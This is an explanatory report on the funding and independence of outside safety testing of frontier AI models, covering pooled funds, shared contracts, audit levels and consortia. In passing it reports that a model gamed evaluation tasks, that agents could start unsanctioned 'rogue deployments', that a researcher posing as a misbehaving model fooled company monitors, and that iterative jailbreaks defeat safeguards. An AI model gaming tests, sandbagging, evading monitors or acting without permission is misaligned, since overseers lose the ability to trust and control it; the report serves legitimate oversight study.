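# Pooled industry funding and shared testing of frontier AI models

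## How outside testing of frontier models is paid for

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A few developers train them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Before releasing one, a developer usually checks it for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, carrying out AI research with little supervision, or deceiving the people in charge of it. Developers do most of this checking themselves, but they also bring in outside organisations as testers. The testers' findings carry extra weight because they did not build the model and do not earn money from selling it.

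Testing is expensive, and developers provide some of the testers' resources, as fees or free use of their models. That gives a tester a reason to be lenient with the company it examines. Various proposals would reduce this dependence by having developers pay jointly through a voluntary fund, shared contracts, an industry-financed standards body, or a levy collected by a regulator. Whether any of them would help depends on what testing involves, what it costs and who pays for it now.

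### What testers do and what they need

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three forms of outside work before a release. In an independent evaluation, a tester receives an early version of the model and uses its own methods to test, for example, whether the model can plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. OpenAI gave some testers of GPT-5 a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals make it hard to tell what a model can do. It let others read the model's written reasoning, which may show signs of deliberate underperformance. In a methodology review, the tester checks the developer's own experiment instead of repeating it. OpenAI chose this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had retrained the model the way a malicious user might, which takes equipment that few outsiders have, and they changed the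 final procedure in response to the reviewers' comments. In expert probing, which is simpler, specialists in fields such as biology try out their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice.

Other testing is not tied to a release date. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use and monitor them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it hard to shut down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent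 weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. In the same four months, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research.

Outside testing takes staff, computing power, access and time. Staff are needed to check raw scores, which can be misleading. METR measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete, and its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that the model had gamed some of the tasks it seemed to have solved. Computing power also affects results. According to the same document, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the limit in a hacking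 test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the new limit. A tester that cannot afford the larger run will underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

Access and time are scarcer still. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. Most can only send it questions and read the answers. Outside evaluators have mostly had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). A common fund could pay for staff and computing power, but without a legal order, only the developer can open its systems or delay a launch.

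### Where the money comes from

Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, charges developers for its work. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), clients generally pay a fair market price, payment may not depend on the outcome, and Apollo takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it had also raised money from outside investors and was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission in its charter. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

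OpenAI offers every outside assessor compensation in cash, free credits for using its models, or both, though some assessors decline. METR accepts the free use but not the cash. Donations from foundations and individuals fund METR, which turns away gifts from employees of frontier developers. It also has support from the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Because a result can depend heavily on the computing budget, these tokens are a substantial gift in kind, and a developer could withdraw them.

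The British government funds the UK AI Security Institute through DSIT, its science and technology ministry, which allots the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The institute therefore does not need fees from developers, but its budget drops by about 9% and then stays flat while the models it tests keep improving.

Many organisations mix these sources. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a \$22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, alongside paid work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Coefficient Giving is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, a group that tests how well safeguards hold up under attack. FAR.AI raised over \$30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over \$30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). Coefficient Giving also backs AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage founded to promote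 auditing (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). A change in Coefficient Giving's priorities would therefore affect several of these groups at once. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Grants on this scale weaken the claim that funding is insufficient, at least for the best-known groups, but they don't make it more predictable.

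*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. It traces each evaluation to the organisation behind it, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal and about 166 came from outside organisations. Different developers use the same outside evaluators, and in some cases fund them. The money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

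The map can show only what evaluators and funders disclose, and disclosure varies by developer. Brundage and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessment without naming the assessor. If there are undisclosed funders, funding could be more or less concentrated than the map shows. A tally of evaluations also gives an afternoon's benchmark run the same weight as a month of expert work, so the 68% describes what is in the system cards and is a poor measure of how effort or money divides between insiders and outsiders.

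### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence they justify, and give a rough price for each level.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | Length | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system, through an interface for sending it queries; a little non-public information | A few weeks to a few months | \$300,000 to \$600,000 |
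| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, some of their inner workings, internal documents, staff in several departments | Months | \$1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models in full, and any process or decision in the company | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | As above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

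AAL-1 is close to what developers commission today. The auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust and might report, after three weeks, that it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the developer's own tests and confirms that it examined the same model that the public uses. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud. AAL-3 should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for cases in which the auditor must assume, as arms control inspectors do, that the company is actively trying to deceive it. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

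The prices are rough estimates, labeled in the paper as having "very high uncertainty." Automation might lower them, and bigger computing budgets might raise them again. The levels are more informative than the prices because the payment rules get stricter at higher levels. An AAL-2 auditor has to spread its revenue across clients, while an AAL-3 auditor has to be paid by someone other than the company it audits. A developer willing to pay for an AAL-3 audit therefore could not do so directly, and someone would first have to set up another way of paying.

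Even the AAL-2 condition is hard to meet in so small an industry. In financial auditing, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is typically considered a threat to the firm's independence. A tester whose only clients were five developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or testers with other lines of business.

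### The trouble with "auditee pays"

An arrangement in which a company chooses and pays its own examiner is usually called "auditee pays". *Frontier AI Auditing* warns in an appendix that auditors competing for these contracts have a reason to please the client, which can bias their judgement whether or not they notice. Audits could then become rubber stamps, as the paper says happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. OpenAI and Apollo Research both rule out payment that depends on results, which removes the most direct incentive to favour the client. But the auditor still depends on the client for the next contract and for access to the next model.

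The appendix lists other possible payers. Insurers could pay for audits, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. Regulators could administer a pool of funds. Business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors could contribute, or an industry body or independent entity could raise an industry-wide levy. These options could also be combined. The appendix singles out payment by insurers or regulators as meriting particular attention, and adds that even a small levy could in some cases expand auditing substantially. Because evidence on how the alternatives perform is limited, it calls for research rather than recommending a model.

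The body of the paper calls for urgent work on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026. In Illinois, SB 315 requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with the law, so developers still hire their own auditors.

### Five decisions that pooling runs together

A tester's independence depends on who pays it, who chooses it, who sets the scope of the test, who controls access to the model, and who publishes the results. Different people can do each of these things, so a tester is not necessarily independent just because someone other than the developer pays it.

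Under the contracts from which OpenAI has published excerpts, the developer controls most of the arrangement. It offers payment, invites the tester and grants access to the model. It also reviews the tester's report, must approve it in writing before publication, and treats the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. The tester has freedom in its methods because OpenAI defines independent evaluations as open-ended work.

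Decisions were divided differently for METR's risk report. No developer paid METR in cash. METR designed the process and wrote the conclusions, and the four companies had no right to approve the public report. They did decide what non-public information it could contain, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of that information. Even with no fee to lose, METR says its work relies on good relations with the companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and smaller judgement calls, such as how hard to contest a redaction. In some cases it held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its findings, and there is no sign that the companies dictated any of them.

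Public rules can change one part of a testing arrangement without changing the rest. In Illinois, the statute sets the scope of the audit, but the developer picks the auditor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Kahn describes it, asks developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access, which covers the cost of using the model but not the evaluators' labour. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, which publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers do, but developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily and keep considerable control over the terms.

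A pooled fund changes who pays for testing, but it changes the other four decisions only if its rules require it. If each member still picked its own tester, limited the tester's access and approved the report, developers would keep most of their current influence.

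## A voluntary fund that chooses and pays the testers

The quickest way to change who pays is for developers to voluntarily put money into a common fund that hires the testers, because no legislature has to act first. A tester can then publish an unwelcome result about one developer without losing a client, because its client is the fund. A steady income would also let testers keep staff between product launches. The fund can also pay for work that helps every developer but that no single developer has much reason to pay for, such as a test that anyone can run or an experiment involving several companies' models.

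Developers have already set up a pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, but it pays for research. The AI Assessment Fund, proposed in 2025, would raise far more money and use it to test particular companies' models.

### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry body for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. The AI Safety Fund followed three months later. According to the FMF's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the four companies and four philanthropic donors together committed over \$10 million. The donors were Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The companies presented the fund as a way to keep a promise they made at the White House that year to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems.

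OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) carries the same announcement and notes in a footnote that the Packard Foundation intended to give but had not yet formally committed. Neither version breaks down the total by donor, so the developers' share is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the fund at \$12 million.

At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund, with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grant-makers. Meridian began the first round of grants in April 2024, in which 12 recipients it had approached directly received a total of \$4 million. The recipients worked on tests for biological risks, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI.

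Meridian issued open calls for the second round in November and December 2024, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on cybersecurity, offered \$350,000 to \$600,000 for projects of up to a year. The round drew over 100 proposals. The FMF, which had taken over the fund by then, awarded 11 grants worth more than \$5.2 million in November 2025 and named the winners in December. The average grant was about \$470,000, up from \$333,000 in the first round.

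The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists universities, companies and several established testers among the winners. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is testing whether AI agents can do tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Apollo Research, which takes no separate grants from companies it evaluates, accepted one from this fund to build software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming. If Apollo sees pooled money differently from a single company's grant, a fund can support testers that developers could not support directly.

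Applications for the cybersecurity grants closed on 20 January 2025, and the awards came about ten months later. A fund this slow could not commission pre-release tests, which often have to fit into days or weeks. To commission them, a fund would need a list of approved testers and standing contracts with them before a model arrived.

The published figures imply that about \$2.8 million is left, before running costs. The real balance may be smaller, because the executive director's letter in the annual report states that more than \$10 million has already been allocated, which exceeds the total of the two rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research on urgent problems. The Forum's *Publications* page lists work up to July 2026 but no new grants since December 2025.

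### What the grants paid for

None of the fund's published grant titles describes a test of an unreleased model, and its rules mostly excluded such tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limited funding to research on "deployed versions" of frontier models. The cybersecurity call and the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents repeated this condition. The biosecurity call had looser eligibility rules, which covered frontier models, their applications and related tools such as software for designing biological molecules. However, the biosecurity grants the Forum has described went to building tests and studying their results, and none went to checking a particular model before its launch.

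Research grants can still improve pre-release testing. SecureBio used money from the first round to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Developers' safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. A developer can run a test like this on a new model before release at little extra cost, and results from different companies become easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a second product, about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats from the firm Nemesys Insights. In December 2025 the prompts were still unpublished, pending a review of whether the material itself was dangerous.

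The best example of what shared money can buy is a laboratory trial that the FMF funded with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The FMF paid its share directly rather than through the AI Safety Fund's grant rounds. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks using harmless materials to practice tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

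Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference just missed statistical significance, and its members tended to get further through each procedure. But so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

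A single developer could have paid for a trial of its own model, but it would have had less reason to pay for one in which participants moved freely between three competitors' products, which is closer to what a real novice would do. The trial also found a gap between test scores and laboratory results, which matters to every company that relies on written tests. However, the trial ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, too late to inform the release of any of the models used.

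The trial shows how much influence funders can keep even when someone else does the work. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. Staff from six developers also helped with the design and operations. The FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that decided whether the results could be published. Such a board makes sense when a study might help someone make a weapon, and there is no sign that either funder tried to suppress anything. But the main finding was reassuring for developers, so the board never had to decide whether to release one that would have embarrassed them.

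### From Meridian to the Frontier Model Forum

In its calls for proposals, the AI Safety Fund promised that it was independent of its funders and that criticism of them would not count against an applicant. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing. In its notice of the handover to the FMF, the fund praised its new manager's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging safety priorities. Those connections may well help grantees get information and technical support, but they also mean that four of the fund's donors now help govern the body that manages it.

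The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category that covers trade associations. According to its *Our mission* page, it is funded by member fees, does no lobbying and is governed by a board of member representatives. The FMF's tax return, reproduced by the data site Siviq, shows that each voting member appoints one director. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, bringing the membership to six, and the annual report lists six directors, one from each company. Four of them work in policy or public affairs.

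The tax return shows \$2 million in membership dues for the year to June 2024, an average of \$500,000 for each of the four founders. The FMF spent about \$1 million that year and made no grants. Its revenue rose to \$3 million the following year, again \$500,000 for each of six members. Dues on this scale can support a small staff and some research, but not a programme of regular tests on every member's models.

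Nothing in the public record suggests that the donors pushed Meridian out. But the fund's independence rested on a contract with one outside organisation, and when Meridian closed, control passed to the donors' own association. The effect on the second round is hard to judge because applications had closed months before the handover, and it is unclear from the FMF's announcement whether Meridian had already chosen the winners. The stakes were also modest, since a grant to build a general test does not pay anyone to judge a particular company's product. A fund that hired testers to examine its own donors' products would need stronger protection, such as a separate legal entity, a board that donors do not appoint, and a named successor if the administrator fails.

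Developers sometimes pay into funds that others run. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the project's total funding at £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, and Microsoft also gave support, according to a February 2026 government announcement reposted by Granted AI. The project does not test developers' products, so its donors take less of a risk than they would in a testing fund. Still, their support makes it hard to argue that companies will contribute only when their own association holds the money.

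### The AI Assessment Fund

Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute and Alejandro Tlaie of SaferAI proposed the AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Both organizations are nonprofits that work on risks from AI. Koivula and Tlaie modeled the fund on German boiler inspection. In 1865 a steam boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜV.

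That association insured the boilers it inspected, so a careless inspection could cost it money. The AI Assessment Fund would lack this safeguard, at least at first, because it would not bear the cost of a missed danger. Its honesty would therefore depend on its rules. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will eventually give discounts to companies that pass credible assessments, but they admit that global, systemic risks are much harder to insure than local ones.

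Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the FMF would start by bringing together its founding members and providing the first money, perhaps by enlarging the AI Safety Fund. Each developer would then contribute a suggested 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which goes mostly to data centres and their chips. The fund would grow automatically as companies built more, and philanthropists could add to it.

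An independent nonprofit would hold the money and take advice from industry and civil society. It would decide which testers were eligible, looking for a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and good internal security. It would also approve testing methods and update them as the technology changed. Academics, nonprofits and the industry would have a say in these requirements.

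When a developer's model was due for assessment, the fund would choose and pay an eligible tester. The tester would need enough access to assess the model, and encrypted analysis or a sealed computing environment could protect the developer's trade secrets and model weights. After a set period, a different tester would take over that developer's assessments, much as companies listed in the United Kingdom must periodically change their auditors. Testers could report pressure through a protected channel, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions.

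Having the fund choose testers stops a developer from picking a lenient one, and rotating them limits the friendships and habits that can develop over a long contract. The reporting channel covers pressure unrelated to fees, such as a threat to end access early. If the fund grew out of the FMF, it would probably have to build that channel from scratch, because the FMF reported having no whistleblower policy on its tax return for the year to June 2024. That was the FMF's first year, however, and it may have adopted one since.

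Rotation would be harder than it is in accounting. Only a few organisations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and a newcomer has to learn a developer's systems before it can find much. If only three testers could do a given job, each would soon return to the same developer. The fund would have to spend some of its money training new testers before rotation could do much good.

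The plan requires "sufficient access" but includes no way to make a developer provide it or delay a launch until the tester has finished. It also has no rule about who publishes the results. A developer could therefore accept a tester it did not choose, give it three days with the model, and keep the report private. Members could close both gaps by signing an agreement that sets a minimum testing period and gives the tester the right to publish, subject to a review for dangerous information.

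### What 0.05% would buy

At a rate of 0.05%, a company with \$19 billion in qualifying capital spending would pay \$9.5 million, presumably each year, and a company with \$100 billion would pay \$50 million. Koivula and Tlaie chose these two spending figures because they marked the range among leading companies when they wrote. They note that the resulting contributions are of the same order as the fees that large American companies pay their financial auditors.

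Applied to 2026 budgets, the same rate would raise \$500,000 for every \$1 billion of qualifying spending. The table shows how much different levels of spending would raise and how many audits one company's contribution could pay for, using the January 2026 price estimates from Brundage and colleagues. The \$200 billion row illustrates how the fund would grow if a company's spending doubled from the top of the 2025 range.

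| Qualifying capital spending | Contribution at 0.05% | Limited audits (AAL-1) at \$300,000 to \$600,000 | Moderate audits (AAL-2) at \$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$19 billion | \$9.5 million | 15 to 31 | 9 |
| \$100 billion | \$50 million | 83 to 166 | 50 |
| \$200 billion | \$100 million | 166 to 333 | 100 |

The last column gives maximums, because \$1 million is the lowest price for a moderate audit. All the numbers are based on rough prices and exclude the cost of running the fund.

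Even so, the sums are large compared with what developers pool today. One company at the bottom of the range would contribute almost as much in a year as the AI Safety Fund raised in total at its launch. Under the formula, a company that spent just \$1 billion would owe \$500,000, which equals the FMF's average dues. Four limited audits a year for each of the FMF's six members would cost between \$7.2 million and \$14.4 million in total, and a single large contributor could cover that several times over. At this rate the fund would run out of qualified testers, or of time with unreleased models, well before it ran out of money. The surplus would be better spent on deeper audits and on trials like that of Hong and colleagues than on more of the brief tests that developers already buy.

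The contribution base needs more work. Koivula and Tlaie apply the rate to companies' total capital spending, but their proposal would count only spending related to general-purpose AI. A company that also builds warehouses or ordinary cloud services would owe less than the table shows, and would have a reason to classify as much spending as possible as unrelated to general-purpose AI. A developer that rents its computing power may record the rent as an operating cost and owe very little, however capable its models are. The administrator would need a common definition of the spending that counts, probably including rented computing power, and the right to check members' figures.

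### If a contributor leaves

Because the fund is voluntary, a developer can stop paying. Suppose it had five members, two spending \$100 billion a year each and three spending \$19 billion each. It would collect \$128.5 million, and would lose \$50 million of that, or 39%, if one of the large members left. The two biggest spenders would have far more influence than the others because their leaving would reduce the fund's income the most.

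This still improves on direct payment in one respect, because a developer that leaves can't single out a critical tester. The administrator can spread the loss so that the critic loses no more than any other tester. But an administrator who is worried about a large member leaving may choose gentler testers without being asked. The plan's sanctions have a similar problem, since the most obvious penalty for a company that retaliates is expulsion, which would also free it from paying and from being tested.

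Longer commitments would help. The Frontier Model Forum already asks companies, in its *Membership* criteria, to support its safety work financially for at least three years. A testing fund could go further and collect several years' contributions in advance, or require a year's notice and keep a reserve large enough to finish the contracts it had signed. At \$100 billion of annual spending, a three-year payment would be \$150 million. The AI Safety Fund's history gives some support for paying in advance, since its money outlasted its first administrator and financed a second round. But a single donation is limited. The fund has grown only from over \$10 million to \$12 million since 2023, and its managers are now deciding how to spend what is left. Companies may be unwilling to commit so much when a rival can stay out and pay nothing.

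A reserve can replace a departing member's money for a while, but the fund would still lose access to that company's unreleased models and internal systems. It could keep testing the models the company sells to the public, if the terms of use allowed it. For that developer, the fund's work would shrink to roughly what the AI Safety Fund has paid for since 2024.

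## Shared contracts and testing consortia

A developer unwilling to pay into a common fund for years might still agree to buy its tests on the same terms as its rivals. Governments and large companies often buy services this way, through a framework agreement. Buyers and suppliers settle the general terms once, and each buyer then orders individual jobs, known as "call-offs", when it needs them. The buyers share no fund, so a company that leaves withdraws only its own orders.

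### One test from request to report

Frontier developers have not announced a shared testing contract, but the problems with current contracts suggest what one would need to contain. The access terms would set a minimum testing period, the model versions a tester may use and the tester's computing budget. One confidentiality agreement would cover every member. A price list would set a fee for each type of test, and the publication terms would specify what a developer may remove from a report and how quickly it must respond to a draft. Some of the wording could come from AEF-1, a standard on access and independence written by testers.

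Suppose five developers and four testers have signed a shared agreement. One developer plans to release a model in eight weeks and wants to know how much it could help someone attack computer networks. It sends the agreement's coordinator a request with the type of test and the date the model will be ready. The coordinator checks which testers have the right skills and no conflict of interest, and assigns the one whose turn it is. Because the agreement already sets the terms, the order for the test can be just a page long.

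The tester gets four weeks with the model, including a version that refuses fewer requests. It first runs the tests it uses on every member's models, then spends the remaining time on attacks suited to this model. The developer has a week to point out factual errors in the draft report and any passages that would help an attacker. The tester decides which corrections to accept, and the coordinator settles disputes about dangerous passages. The developer pays the listed fee whatever the result, and the tester publishes its report on the day of the release.

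These numbers are only illustrative, and the coordinator matters more than any of them. If developers could choose freely among the four testers, the most accommodating one would probably get the most orders, even with identical contracts. The coordinator could be a small nonprofit or a public body. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues suggest in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that governments could broker relationships between testers and AI companies.

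### A 2023 plan for an international consortium

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organisation that would do the coordinator's job on a much larger scale. Its members would be frontier developers and independent testers, and it would work closely with governments. Members with a conflict of interest might have no say in its decisions or standards.

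The consortium would pass information between testers, developers and regulators. When a test revealed a dangerous capability, the consortium would organise a joint response, such as a pause by every developer whose models might have the same capability. It would also write testing standards, update them quickly, advise regulators and certify testers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues expected the existing market to fail in several ways. They listed six outside testers in September 2023 and thought only the RAND Corporation had a strong record of objective research. They wrote that the other five had strong ties to the developers. They also feared that if the law required every model to pass an accredited tester's evaluation, strict testers would have to relax their standards or lose business to lenient ones. Testers might also all focus on one subject, such as deception, and leave other risks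 uncovered. A tester that discovered a new danger had no common channel for warning the rest.

Under the proposed remedy, developers would no longer choose their testers. The consortium would divide the work on each frontier model among several testers according to their strengths, and each would recommend approving or rejecting the model. It might also hide the testers' identities from the developer, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this would work in such a close-knit field. It would certify only a few testers for each type of risk, so that they would compete on rigor. It would also set prices, which could draw testers into neglected subjects, but the researchers noted that fixing prices might require an exception to US antitrust law.

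The plan left open who would pay. Testers could charge developers and pass on part of the fee as dues, governments could subsidise the work, or the two could share the cost. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were interested in CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state contributes according to the size of its economy but has one vote. Large contributors have occasionally tried to gain more influence over CERN, mostly without success. Their lack of success is encouraging, but CERN does not publish safety findings about its members' products.

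Three years later, no consortium assigns testers to frontier developers in this way, although parts of the plan exist separately. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought might take on some of the work, became the AI Security Institute and tests models itself. Independent testers have more money than in 2023, but the collaborations formed since then mostly share methods, and developers still decide who examines their unreleased models.

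### What existing collaborations share

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and brought in more than 280 organisations. NIST expected members to contribute expertise, models, data, infrastructure or space for researchers. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and widened its goals to include promoting AI adoption and American technology.

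The consortium now has six task groups. One drafts standards for testing AI systems, another looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and a third, on chemical and biological security, is restarting after a break. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* notes that NIST may also set up national-security research groups and choose their members itself. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July, NIST said that it expected work to resume in earnest in August and that it "does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members must include that statement when they publicise their membership, which makes it harder to present membership as a safety certificate.

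A separate part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests particular models for the government. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI also leads a taskforce on national-security testing that, according to NIST, included more than 10 agencies by May 2026. The consortium could help CAISI and private testers agree on methods, but a developer can be a member without submitting any models for testing.

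MLCommons, an industry association that began by measuring the speed of AI hardware and software, has since built a common test called AILuminate. The benchmark sends a chatbot prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons, and grades the answers on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing problems found in an earlier version, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). Ghosh, Luger and colleagues write in *AILuminate* (2025) that anyone could join the working group, which made design decisions by consensus.

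Developers had a large part in the MLCommons benchmark. One of the effort's three chairs worked at Google, and employees of Google and Meta were among the authors. Companies that sponsored the benchmark could have their systems included in the first results. But MLCommons selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in their models, so a leading developer could not avoid a grade by declining to sponsor.

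AILuminate also has rules to keep the results comparable. It keeps some prompts hidden so that developers cannot train their models on them. A developer that advertises a grade must sell the system with the same weights, instructions and safety features that MLCommons tested, and breaking the rules can lead to a permanent ban. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested. Producing comparable grades for that many models would be hard with individually negotiated contracts.

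This uniformity limits how deeply the test can examine each model. Version 1.0 assesses a single answer to a single message, and a refusal reveals little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a tool that keeps adjusting its prompts to get past a model's defences. The prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, and techniques that worked on one system were often less effective on others. A framework agreement would therefore need to fund exploratory work on each model as well as a common test. Thurnherr and colleagues similarly distinguish tests that suit many models from hand-built methods that require repeated work with a particular one.

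MLCommons also shows why publication terms matter. When it first measured how well systems resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, it removed the systems' names from the results. Its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that three systems earned a grade of Very Good and none earned Excellent, but customers could not use these grades to choose between models without knowing which systems earned them.

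Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, agreed in 2025 to develop tests with the US AI Safety Institute. Scale would run them, so a developer could test a model once and share the results with government institutes in several countries. Scale mentioned mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects, which are not closely related to bioweapons or loss of control. Testing was voluntary, developers chose whether to share the results, and the announcement named no developer that had signed up. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale. Meta's rivals might reasonably refuse to show Scale an unreleased model, so a framework agreement would need rules on who may own a tester.

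In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic directly tested the safety of each other's publicly released models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In OpenAI's tests for made-up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes.

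Competitors are capable testers with a commercial reason to look for each other's faults, but they also have a reason to hold back when the rival is about to publish findings about them. With only one exchange and no outside tester to repeat the work, it is hard to know which motive was stronger. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release. Few companies would want to give a rival weeks of access to an unreleased model.

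### How banks audit a cloud provider together

European banks have much more experience of examining suppliers together. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a financial firm's contract with a supplier of critical technology to include a right to audit the supplier. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) lets firms that use the same supplier exercise this right together, through pooled audits and security tests. *DORA 252*, an answer from EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, adds that each firm's management must still approve the auditor, scope and method, and that each firm must keep the right to conduct its own audit.

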